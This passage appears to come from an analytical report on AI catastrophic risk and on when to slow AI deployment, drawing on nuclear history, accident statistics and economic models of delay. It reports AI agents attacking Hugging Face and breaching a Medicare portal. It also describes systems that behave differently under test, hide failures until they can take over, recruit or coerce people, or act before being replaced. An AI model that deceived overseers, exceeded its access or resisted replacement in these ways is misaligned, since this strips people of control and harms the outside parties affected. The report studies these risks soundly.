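Instead, they calculated whether such a fire could keep itself going. Burning nitrogen would gain energy from fusion and lose it as radiation, and the fire could spread only if the gain was greater than the loss. Hans Bethe soon concluded that it would not be. In 1946, a year after the first test explosion, Teller and two colleagues wrote up a fuller calculation. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about reactions that nobody had measured, and still found that the losses were always greater. Even so, they called further work "highly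 desirable".

Arthur Compton, who oversaw part of the project, later discussed how much risk he would have accepted. By the novelist Pearl Buck's account of their 1959 interview, he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had ever been any such chance. With a world population of about 2.3 billion, Compton's limit corresponds to an expected toll of 6,900 people:

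2,300,000,000 × 3/1,000,000 = 6,900

That is a surprisingly high number for a strict limit, and it counts only people alive at the time.

Calculations can also be wrong. In 1954, American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that a very low estimate of risk is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Suppose a calculation puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake. If the risk would be 1% in that case, the mistake adds

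1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

which is 10,000 times the original estimate.

People who want to slow AI can fairly cite the 1942 episode as a precedent for settling a question before a test that might be the last. Sceptics can cite it too, because the disaster was impossible and the physicists ruled it out without giving up the bomb. The main difference from AI is that the physicists had equations for the gain and loss of energy, while nobody has an equation that predicts whether a trained AI system will try to take control.

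### Small accidents and very large ones

Without such an equation, people may try to judge the worst AI accident from the ones that have already happened. How well this works depends on how accident sizes vary. A common model gives the chance that an accident will be larger than some size x:

P(X greater than x) = (m/x)^a

Here m is the smallest accident counted, and a measures how quickly larger accidents become rare. When a is small, very large accidents are fairly common, and statisticians say that the distribution has a heavy tail. Out of 1,000 accidents, the expected numbers above two sizes are:

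| a | More than 10 times m | More than 1,000 times m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 398 | 63 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 8 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.001 |

If a is 2, an accident 1,000 times larger than the smallest almost never happens. If a is 0.7, accidents that large will probably happen several times, and a few accidents will cause most of the total harm. The average harm from past accidents is then a poor predictor of future harm, because one new accident can cause more harm than all the earlier ones combined.

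A short record can't distinguish these cases very well. Suppose investigators have 30 accidents and estimate that a is 0.7. The standard error is about 0.7/√30, or 0.13, so the true value could easily be between 0.45 and 0.95. About 45 accidents in 1,000 would exceed 1,000 times m if a were 0.45, but only one or two would if a were 0.95.

The costs of nuclear accidents seem to have a very heavy tail. In the records that Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette collected for *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a single accident accounted for about 60% of the total damage. When a heavy-tailed distribution has a tail exponent, *a*, below 1, the largest event makes up about 1 − *a* of the total on average. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), a companion paper, therefore matches the 60% to an *a* of 0.4. These figures measure damage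 in dollars, and nuclear power can have a heavy tail of costs and still kill far fewer people than coal.

The companion paper also finds that the largest accidents are bigger than even this model predicts. It calls them "dragon kings", meaning outliers produced by a separate mechanism. Once a release of radiation passes some threshold, it appears to escalate uncontrollably into a disaster, whose cost depends partly on where the plant is. The evidence is limited because very few accidents have been that large, and the tests have less statistical power when they cover only the 20 largest.

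A dragon king is a more serious problem for trial and error than an ordinary heavy tail. With a heavy tail, someone who collects data on enough small accidents can at least estimate how common large ones will be. But a dragon king comes from a different mechanism that takes over above some threshold, so no amount of data on smaller accidents is enough to estimate how bad it would be. For AI, that threshold could be the ability to escape human control.

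The nuclear industry's record shows that a falling number of incidents can be misleading. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), by Sornette and two colleagues, counts about 3.6 civil nuclear incidents a year between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and slightly more than two a year afterwards, a fall of about two-fifths. The Fukushima accident happened despite this decline. The paper also concludes that the industry's safety analyses greatly underestimate losses.

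Nobody has a long enough record of AI accidents to estimate the parameter *a* for them, and they may not follow this model at all. The nuclear figures show only that a series of survivable accidents is weak evidence that the next one will be survivable.

### Christiano's lectures

Paul Christiano thinks the threshold may be close. He runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. On 9 November, in the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the important decisions, and anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. He thinks many people would probably die during the takeover or soon afterwards.

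Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, expects the danger to grow quickly. He writes that AI may be able to do all AI research within several months to several years. These AI researchers could then improve their successors. If that feedback is strong enough, methods might advance more in six months than they have since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. Developers also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done.

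*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano described AI going from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. On this account, people would have very little time between a warning and a takeover, less than an air crash investigation takes.

People might not recognise an AI accident. Christiano said that a hostile system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against one another. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. He also warned that AI systems already adjust their behaviour when they can tell they are being tested. He said AI may already have reached the point where "our brakes are not good enough", and he wants developers to slow down until the brakes are better.

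Christiano has given several estimates of the risk, and they are easy to confuse:

| When | What he was estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control within one year | 4% |
| 9 September | The same within three years | 15% |
| November lectures | A takeover within three years if developers go as fast as they can | "something like a coin flip" |
| November lectures | Death, enslavement or serious disruption from misaligned AI within one year | "maybe 20 percent" |
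| 16 November | A takeover within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% |

*OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the 20% figure, which is higher partly because it includes collateral damage. The last figure, from an interview in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), is the closest match to the 4% he gave in September. A rise from 4% to 10% changes the odds from 1:24 to 1:9. By Bayes' rule, he must have seen evidence about 2.7 times as likely if a takeover is coming as if it is not.

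For that evidence, Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month and to METR's findings about Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Most of this evidence was not a new accident. If he is right to treat these as warnings, someone who watches only for accidents will miss some of the most important warnings.

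He calls his numbers a way of stating his beliefs and says he has no model that gives precise or stable estimates. They also depend on several uncertain steps, and other specialists are less confident about the first step. In a discussion introduced in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil put the chance of a rapid leap past all human experts before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil does not expect full automation until around 2040.

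Wilkins objects that Christiano's actions undermine his position, because someone who held it would not sit on OpenAI's board. Christiano says he joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly. Even if he is being inconsistent, his position could still be right.

### What Pinker and Alexander disagree about

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued about similar fears that autumn. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate in September. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), writing that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous", though he did not deny that AI is dangerous. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review of the exchange, Robbins (2026) observes that both men want to regulate AI and neither wants to ban it.

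One of Pinker's arguments implies that people might get a chance to correct their mistakes. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Experiments take time and often go wrong. If an AI system, like its makers, had to learn by trial and error, it would probably fail several times before it could overpower people, and people would see those failures.

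In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander quotes this argument and replies that he needs only a much simpler claim. His claim is that each generation of models is more intelligent than the last, in the ordinary sense of the word, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just below human level. He adds that Pinker has doubted further progress since 2019 and has repeatedly been wrong. In their 2022 debate, for example, Pinker did not expect larger models to overcome simple failures of arithmetic, but GPT-4 later did.

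This is a good answer to anyone who expects AI to stop improving, but it does not fully answer the point about experiments. A system can be far more intelligent than any person and still not know how a particular army or power grid will react. How much this ignorance protects people depends on what the system needs to learn. Mathematics and programming need no physical experiments, and AI has advanced very quickly in both. A system could also learn a lot about people from the millions who talk to it every day. According to Patel's summary of the Christiano interview, even a system trained entirely inside a data centre might end up too capable for people to control.

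Pinker's much longer November essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), returned to the subject by quoting *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander wrote with Kokotajlo and others. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI appears to be safe and helps cure most diseases and end poverty. After covering much of the land with factories and solar panels, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. According to Robbins, Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points".

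The ending is only a scenario, but it describes the case in which gradual correction fails most completely. The AI has a reason to hide small failures, so people see none, and the safety record looks best just before the disaster. Pinker is right that a vivid story is not evidence that this will happen. But the story does show that a long run of good behaviour isn't enough on its own to establish that a system is safe, since a hostile system waiting for its chance would behave the same way.

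### Would smaller failures come first?

Sceptics can accept that a final accident is possible and still expect plenty of survivable ones before it. Mathias Biilmann, who works at the software company Netlify, argues this in *Natural pacing through human accountability* (2026). He thinks a jump from "all is good" to "extermination" with no serious accidents in between is the least likely part of the story. He cites the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents as proof that the smaller failures have already begun, which he considers mainly good. He argues that if courts and customers hold companies responsible, those that keep causing accidents will have to slow down or go out of business. His example is the robotaxi company Cruise, which collapsed after it expanded too soon and one of its cars was in an accident with a pedestrian.

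Many AI systems will probably be able to attempt something harmful before any can take control, and some will try too early. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked in large numbers for days, but a much smaller company discovered and stopped them.

A more capable system might wait until it is likely to succeed before acting against its developers. Developers also correct the failures they notice, so the remaining failures will tend to be ones they can't see. But waiting is also risky for the system, because its developers may replace it within months with a successor that may have different goals. A system that expects to be replaced might act while it is still likely to fail, and its attempt would warn people of the danger.

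Biilmann's argument also works only if people respond strongly enough to an accident. Cruise's cars could not hide from regulators or persuade anyone to keep them on the road, but a more capable AI might. Like Mark Zuckerberg's point about legal action, the argument also depends on people surviving the accident.

The sceptics' other main argument is that AI has limited power over the physical world. Data centres need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and people run the power stations and factories that supply them. Robots can't yet replace these people, so an AI that killed them in the near future would not last long. Erdil expects that during 2027 AI will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, which is much easier than running a chip factory. Even in *AI 2027*, the AI builds factories before it attacks, and people would have time to notice the factories.

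AI systems still need people to do physical work, which is a strong argument against sudden extinction in the next year or two. It is a weaker argument against loss of control, because a system can pay, persuade or threaten people to do that work. Dictators also depend on farmers and soldiers, yet many have stayed in power for decades, and people might likewise be unable to remove an AI that needed them.

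In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) adds that the real danger is mundane. He cites an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal and thinks AI companies' preoccupation with a "machine god" makes such problems worse. He may be right that this preoccupation distracts them from ordinary security. But better security would also make it harder for a dangerous system to escape, so the two concerns often require the same work.

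The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure for the space shuttle, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100 launches. Challenger had only seven people aboard, but for a technology that might threaten everyone, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of about one in 10 million, which is the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight.

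Christiano's 10% is a million times higher than Price's limit of one in 10 million. The comparison is loose, since one figure is for a year and the other for a single flight, but even if Christiano overestimated the risk a thousandfold, it would still be far above that limit. Pinker's complaint about false precision does little to answer this concern, because nobody can show that a risk is below one in 10 million without being able to calculate it.

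Price's rule has a weakness, because almost anyone can imagine a disaster and claim that its probability is not quite zero. He partly deals with this by advising people to listen to experts, but experts in AI disagree. Under the rule, a small probability is also only enough reason to take a danger seriously, not necessarily to stop work. The physicists of 1942 took the danger seriously by doing a calculation, and they could then carry on. AI developers would need comparably good evidence that their next system can't take control, and a record of accidents that everyone survived does not provide it.

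## When is it worth waiting, and who bears the cost?

Whether a delay would prevent more harm than it causes depends on how dangerous the technology is, how people would discover the danger, and whether they could still withdraw the technology afterwards. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, and several have recently applied their methods to AI. Most add up benefits and harms across the whole population, without considering whether the people who bear the risk agreed to it or get anything in return.

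### Keeping the choice open

A choice has option value if keeping it open lets people decide later with better information. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher established the idea in economics in 1974, as did Claude Henry in a separate paper that year. A government that leaves a valley alone can still build a dam there later, but it cannot bring the valley back after flooding it. Leaving the valley alone is therefore worth more than a simple comparison of the two uses suggests, provided the government will learn something in the meantime.

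To see how this works, take a technology that yields benefits of 10 in each of two periods (all the numbers are invented). It has a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case a period of use also does 20 of harm. One period of use reveals whether it is dangerous, and people then stop using a dangerous one. Adopting it now is worth

10 − 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 14

Alternatively, people could wait one period while researchers find out, and adopt the technology only if it is safe. Waiting is worth

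0.8 × 10 = 8

So people should adopt it now. If the danger would do 100 units of harm, adopting now is worth −2 and waiting is still worth 8, so they should wait. The later period is worth 8 whether they adopt now or wait, so the decision depends on whether the benefit of using the technology now exceeds the expected harm. In this example, the benefit equals the expected harm when the danger would do 50 units of harm.

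An accident can make waiting the better choice by raising the estimated chance of danger. Suppose a dangerous technology would do 40 units of harm. At a 20% chance of danger, adopting now is worth 10 and waiting 8. If an accident raises the chance to 30%, adopting now is worth 5 and waiting 7. By Bayes' rule, an accident raises the chance this much if it is about 1.7 times as likely with a dangerous technology as with a safe one. When the decision is close, fairly weak evidence is therefore enough to justify a delay.

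Researchers may not be able to find the danger, though. If only use can reveal it and danger would cost 100, people who wait learn nothing, and they would still expect to lose 10 by using the technology for a period. They could instead try it at one-tenth scale. If the harm shrinks with the scale, the trial is worth

1 − 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 7

That is almost as good as waiting for research that is certain to succeed, and better than waiting for research with less than a seven-in-eight chance of success. If the harm stays at 100 however small the trial is, the trial is worth −11:

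| What people do in the first period | Danger costs 20 | Danger costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Use the technology fully | 14 | −2 |
| Wait for research that will succeed | 8 | 8 |
| Run a one-tenth trial, and the harm shrinks with it | 8.6 | 7 |
| Run a one-tenth trial, and the harm does not shrink | 5 | −11 |

Aaron Wildavsky's advice to sample the unknown in small doses works when small doses do little harm. Wiring a tenth of a city's houses for electricity probably causes about a tenth as many fires as wiring them all. But if an AI system escaped human control, having released it to only a tenth of the customers would not reduce the harm to a tenth.

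So far, people could always stop using a dangerous technology. Suppose they can't, and that a dangerous one does 40 of harm in both periods. Adopting it now is then worth only

2 × (10 − 0.2 × 40) = 4

Waiting for research is worth 8, so it is now better than adopting, although adopting was better when people could stop. Without research, waiting would be worth 2, so the other 6 is the option value.

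A choice of technology can be hard to reverse even when the harm is not physically permanent. The economist Joshua Gans gives the example of light-water reactors in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024). Engineers developed them for American submarines, and companies then used them in power stations. Heavy-water reactors were probably safer and at first cheaper to run, but they fell behind, and switching became expensive.

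### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply this reasoning to a whole economy. They assume the following:

- Each sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one, whose productivity grows faster.
- The new technology may turn out to be harmful. If so, disaster strikes at an unpredictable time, in every sector that is using it.
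- The harm is proportional to how productive the new technology has become, and it is greater than the benefits.
- When disaster strikes, each sector has some chance of being unable to switch back.
- People learn simply because time passes. Each year without a disaster makes them more confident that none is coming.

In their numerical example, the chance that the technology is harmful starts at 20%, and a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years, the chance has fallen to about 8%:

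0.2 × e^(−1) ÷ (0.2 × e^(−1) + 0.8) ≈ 0.08

A sector should switch to the new technology once

extra output this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × loss from being stuck

If every sector could switch back, the right-hand side would be zero, and each sector should switch as soon as the new technology was better. In the model, therefore, the only reason to wait is that people cannot reverse some of the harm.

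Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that people should often adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster. A sector that is stuck suffers damage every year, and the damage grows with the technology. The economists discount future losses at 4% a year. If the damage grows by 2.6% a year, the total loss is about 71 times the first year's damage:

1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026) ≈ 71

If the yearly damage grows by 3.8% a year, the total is 500 times the first year's damage. A mistake does seven times as much total damage at this growth rate as at the lower one, but a sector that switches a year early gains only one year's extra output at either rate. In the paper's example, full adoption should take about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. By the paper's formula, the faster-growing technology should start to spread sooner, after about 9 years instead of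 18, but spread much more slowly.

These numbers are not a good guide to how long people should wait for AI. The new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so sectors gain almost nothing from adopting it at first. Even after 18 years, the slower-growing version is only about 11% better. The model also doesn't work for growth of 4% a year or more, because the discounted benefits would be infinite. Its new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, but AI companies fund much of their development with money from customers. So Acemoglu and Lensman make a case for slow deployment while development continues at full speed.

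The surprising result also depends on harm growing with productivity. The *Online Appendix* to the published article (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes fixed damages instead and finds that faster growth then calls for faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that the harm from many of the feared dangers of AI grows with its abilities. This seems right for hacking and loss of control, but not for ordinary errors such as bad medical advice, which better models should make less often.

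### When only use reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a technology's harms from the passage of time alone, a choice they say they made "mostly for simplicity". In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Gans calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. He assumes that if AI is harmful, the chance that people notice in the first of two periods equals the share of the economy using it, so they learn nothing if nobody uses it.

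This is the assumption that divides the two papers. If people can withdraw AI, Gans finds that his version favours speed. Even people who expect it to do more harm than good at first may want to adopt it everywhere in order to find out. In the earlier example, suppose danger would cost 100 but has only a 15% chance. Full adoption is then worth

10 − 0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × 10 = 3.5

People expect to lose 5 in the first period and gain 8.5 in the second. At a 20% chance of danger, the information is no longer worth the harm.

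Gans's assumption also makes small trials less informative. A one-tenth trial, which always revealed the danger in the earlier example, would reveal it only 10% of the time in his model. If the trial revealed no danger, the chance of danger would fall from 20% to about 18%, which is still much too high to go ahead.

Which version is more realistic depends partly on how rare the harm is. If a fault injures one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has less than a 10% chance of producing a case, while a trial with 50,000 would almost certainly produce at least one.

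When people cannot withdraw AI, Gans's conclusions are closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's. He finds that optimists should adopt it more slowly than they would if they could learn nothing, while some pessimists should use it a little to learn. In the earlier example, the technology does 40 of harm in both periods if it is dangerous. By his formula, people should start by using it in about two-thirds of the economy. That is worth 4.7, compared with 4 for using it everywhere. If researchers could identify the danger without anyone using the technology, waiting would be worth 8.

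Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for things like medicines and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory. He expects them to miss harm that depends on how people respond, such as students losing motivation when AI does their homework. The Hugging Face incident does not fit either model very well. OpenAI discovered the danger through internal tests of its agents, without needing customers to use them. But simply waiting would not have revealed it either, because staff had to run the agents, and doing so harmed an outside company.

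*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both ways of learning. It assumes that a technology's growth cannot be reversed and that the regulator does not know how developers learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology can grow in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. A developer that gains more than society does from success, or suffers less from failure, will tend to go too fast. If it still stays below the cap, it has a reason to be cautious, and society benefits from that caution too, so the regulator only has to prevent excessive speed. Slower growth also preserves the option of stopping later.

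In the June 2026 version of their paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo write that a 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for at least six months seems premature in hindsight. They reason that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm, and that building them had taught people a great deal. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. One intrusion does not prove the letter right, but three years without a serious accident was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

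### Growth, extinction and longer lives

None of these models deals with extinction directly. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, asks how long people should run AI that speeds up economic growth but might wipe them out in any given year. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) summarises Jones's finding that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

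Suppose AI raises incomes by 10% a year and has a 1% annual risk of causing extinction. People run it for T years, then stop and keep their higher incomes. Say a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units, and that each doubling of income adds the same amount. The expected value of a year of life afterwards is then

e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

This is highest when T is 40. Incomes would be about 55 times higher, but people would have accepted a 33% chance of extinction to get there. Now suppose that extra income loses value faster, so that even unlimited wealth could add only 1 unit:

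e^(−0.01T) × (7 − e^(−0.1T))

Under this assumption, the best time to stop is after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. Economists use both assumptions, and nobody has observed how much people would value incomes 55 times higher than today's.

Longer lives make a larger risk worth taking, because an extra year of life may keep its value when an extra dollar does not. On the more cautious assumption, unlimited wealth raises the value of a year from 6 to 7, so people should accept at most a 14% chance of extinction in exchange for it:

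1 − 6/7 ≈ 0.14

If AI also doubled the length of everyone's life, the limit would rise to 57%:

1 − 6/(2 × 7) ≈ 0.57

Jones, too, found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates. The case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends much more on the medical advances it might bring than on the wealth it might create.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety, even assuming that extra income keeps much of its value. That conclusion does not by itself support a delay, because society can spend more on safety without slowing AI development.

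### How long should a delay last?

Bostrom asks what would be best for people who are alive today. He estimates that they have about 40 years left on average, and supposes that a superintelligent AI could extend this to 1,400 years by curing ageing and disease. If it also has a probability x of killing everyone, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with fatal heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery.

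The 97% applies only to a choice between launching immediately and never launching. A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's basic model, people should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work reduces the risk of disaster by more than roughly the share of people who would die that year. His formula gives these delays:

| How much the risk falls each year | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
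|---|---|---|
| 1% of its level | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Recommended delays are shortest when safety work is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because researchers soon finish the most useful work. Bostrom adds many refinements and usually recommends a delay of a few months or years. He would place the delay after developers have built the system but before they deploy it widely, because safety researchers can learn most from the system itself.

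However, his basic model overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die every year. But he also gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so a short delay would deny far fewer of them the chance of a longer life. With a death rate of 0.75%, the eight-month delay in the table becomes about 11 years. Eleven years is a little too long, because the death rate would rise as today's population aged, but the correction still greatly strengthens the case for waiting.

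The delay also depends on how quickly safety work reduces risk, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator could promise without knowing this rate. His main numbers come from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*. In the worked example, there is a 75% chance of catastrophe if developers take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. The regulator wants to keep the risk to about 1% a month, and to delay development by no more than a year so that a rival does not catch up.

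To keep both promises, researchers would have to cut the final model's risk about 57-fold, which means halving it almost six times. In Gan's scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months, even if a company devotes all its computing power to safety. The work would take about 17 months, and the regulator has 30. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator would have to break one of the promises.

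Gan also finds a way to use the time with fairly little loss to customers. In his scenario, a company's computing power doubles every six months, so after a year it has four times as much and can do the development it had planned with an eighth of its computers instead of half. It can then use many of the others for safety. One such plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years, though they get nothing for the first two.

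The 8% is only as reliable as the judgements behind it, and a ceiling of 1% a month would still allow a total risk of 26% over 30 months. But Gan's argument about delay does not depend on his numbers. Each step to a more capable model is risky, and so is each month spent with a dangerous one. Going slowly adds months without making the steps less risky, so a delay reduces the danger only if people use it to make the models safer.

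*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates that a leading developer could pause alone for about 12 months before a rival overtook it. This figure largely restates the model's assumption that a rival would need 12 months to catch up.

### Who agreed to the risk?

All these models add up gains and losses as if they happened to one person, when they actually happen to different people. This is harder to ignore in Guido Calabresi's thought experiment, where an evil god offers a pleasant gift in return for a thousand random young lives a year. In a passage from his 1985 book, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010), he tells his students that the gift can be anything they like as long as it doesn't save lives, a condition he says he will later drop.

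Dropping it brings the story much closer to AI. If the gift saves 5,000 lives a year and kills 1,000 people, refusing it means 4,000 more deaths each year. Someone who still refuses must think it matters how the 1,000 die, and the most obvious reason is that they never agreed to it. Wittasek mentions that 32 of the roughly 230 pilots who flew for the first airmail service were killed. That rate, about one in seven, is appalling, but the pilots had chosen the job. A pedestrian hit by a car made no such choice, and neither did Hugging Face when OpenAI tested its agents.

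The god's lottery is in one way fairer than most real technologies, because everyone enjoys the gift and faces the same risk. In 1889, linemen faced far more danger from electric light than the people who read by it did.

Nobody can opt out of the risk of extinction from AI by refusing to use it. People have at least been warned. In 2023, as Wittasek recounts, the heads of three of the largest AI companies signed a statement that compared this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Society can't require everyone's consent to such risks, because one person could then block any power station. A delay also imposes a risk without consent, on patients who will die before a cure arrives. The most that people can reasonably ask for is that the decision be made by a government they can vote out, which gives them much more say than they would have if a company decided.

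This is where Bostrom's surgical analogy is weakest. A patient risks only his own life, and he can weigh the operation against his own chances without it. Suppose AI would give everyone 20 more years. Someone with 5 years left could accept a risk of up to 80%:

1 − 5/25 = 0.80

Someone with 60 years left should refuse anything above 25%:

1 − 60/80 = 0.25

Bostrom accepts that interests differ in this way. He argues that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from speed, and that society should move faster if it gives extra weight to the worst off. But in his model, everyone gets the longer life as soon as AI arrives. If rich people received the treatments decades earlier, poor people would face the same danger for a much smaller benefit.

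People in the groups his calculation favours may not want the gamble anyway. Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI could keep him from reaching 65. In *full speed ahead*, he reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### Could developers pay for the risk?

If people can't consent to a risk, developers might compensate them for it. Cooter, a law professor at Berkeley, proposes a way to set the amount when someone dies. He starts from a rule named after the American judge Learned Hand, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. If a reasonable person would spend $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the implied loss is

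$100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

Cooter argues that with ideal insurance, damages of this size leave victims in the same position as if those who exposed them to the risk had to pay them for it. He finds that such damages are several times higher than the average American award for fatal car accidents.

Payments of this kind could work for many AI accidents, including intrusions like the one at Hugging Face. They could not work for the largest ones. A one-in-a-million risk of death for all 8 billion people would already require

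8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × $10 million = $80 billion

A 1% risk would require $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. An accident on that scale might leave nobody to pay or receive the money.

Companies that do not pay for all the harm they cause tend to adopt new technology too early. Acemoglu and Lensman consider a disaster that would cost society four times a sector's output but cost the sector's own companies only twice that output. By their formula, those companies would adopt the technology after about 29 years, although society should wait about 40.

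Companies may also move too slowly, because innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, by William Nordhaus's estimate. If a technology brings benefits of 100 and harm of 10, and its creator keeps 2 but must pay for all the harm, the creator will abandon something worth 90 to society. But if the harm is 150 and the creator pays for only 1% of it, the creator still makes a profit of 0.5 while society loses 50. Whether companies move too fast therefore depends on how the share of the harm they pay for compares with the share of the benefit they keep. Companies could afford to pay for only a tiny share of the harm from a very large accident, so in that case the danger is that they will move too fast.

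### Later generations

Most of the benefits of a successful technology go to people who live later, and they cannot compensate the people it harmed early on, such as John Feeks. If later generations are also much richer, as they have been for two centuries, rushing a technology harms worse-off people for the benefit of better-off ones. A delay instead protects people from early accidents and makes later generations wait a little longer for the benefits.

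Extinction is different, because later generations would lose everything. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out of his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and in the version he posted on a forum, he warns that his analysis does not cover everything that matters to the best timing overall. Including future people can change the answer greatly. If humanity might otherwise survive for a million years at its present size, a year's delay gives up about a millionth of that future, so for future people's sake the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one in a million. In 2003, Bostrom argued that very long delays could be justified on these grounds.

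Not everyone thinks that people who do not yet exist have such a strong claim, and it competes with the claims of people who are dying now. But it does show that people who care mainly about their own survival have the strongest reason to hurry. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that they should accept larger gambles than would be rational for humanity. An ageing chief executive who hopes AI will cure his diseases has this reason to hurry, even if he never thinks of it in those terms. Bostrom worries about the opposite case, in which those in charge are always healthy enough to wait another few years, so the launch never comes.

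## Which kinds of slowdown fit which accidents?

Regulators of other technologies have usually had several choices besides carrying on and stopping, though the debate about AI often treats those as the only two. Which choice makes sense depends on what an accident has revealed. A slowdown should cover everything that might share the fault, and it should end when someone has shown that the fault is gone.

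### From a repair to a general halt

Five responses cover most of the range:

| Response | Accident evidence that would justify it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair one practice | The cause lies in how people did one particular job | An independent check finds that the repair works |
| Withdraw one product | Harm is concentrated among users of one product, and similar products seem safe | The product passes a test that would have caught the fault |
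| Limit use in some sectors | The fault does little harm in most uses but could be deadly in a few | Those sectors have safeguards that contain the fault |
| Hold back the next generation | The present version did little harm, but a more capable one with the same fault could do far more | The new version passes a test agreed in advance |
| Halt the whole field | Several makers may share the fault, and the next accident could be very large or irreversible | Makers resume one at a time, as each shows that its own work is safe |

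New York's removal of wires in 1889 limited one use of electricity, since it left Edison's underground cables running. A regulator who doesn't yet know what caused an accident can't target the fault, so they may need a wider response at first, which they can narrow as investigators learn more. Two short halts, one of a vaccine and one of an aircraft, are examples.

### The polio vaccine in 1955

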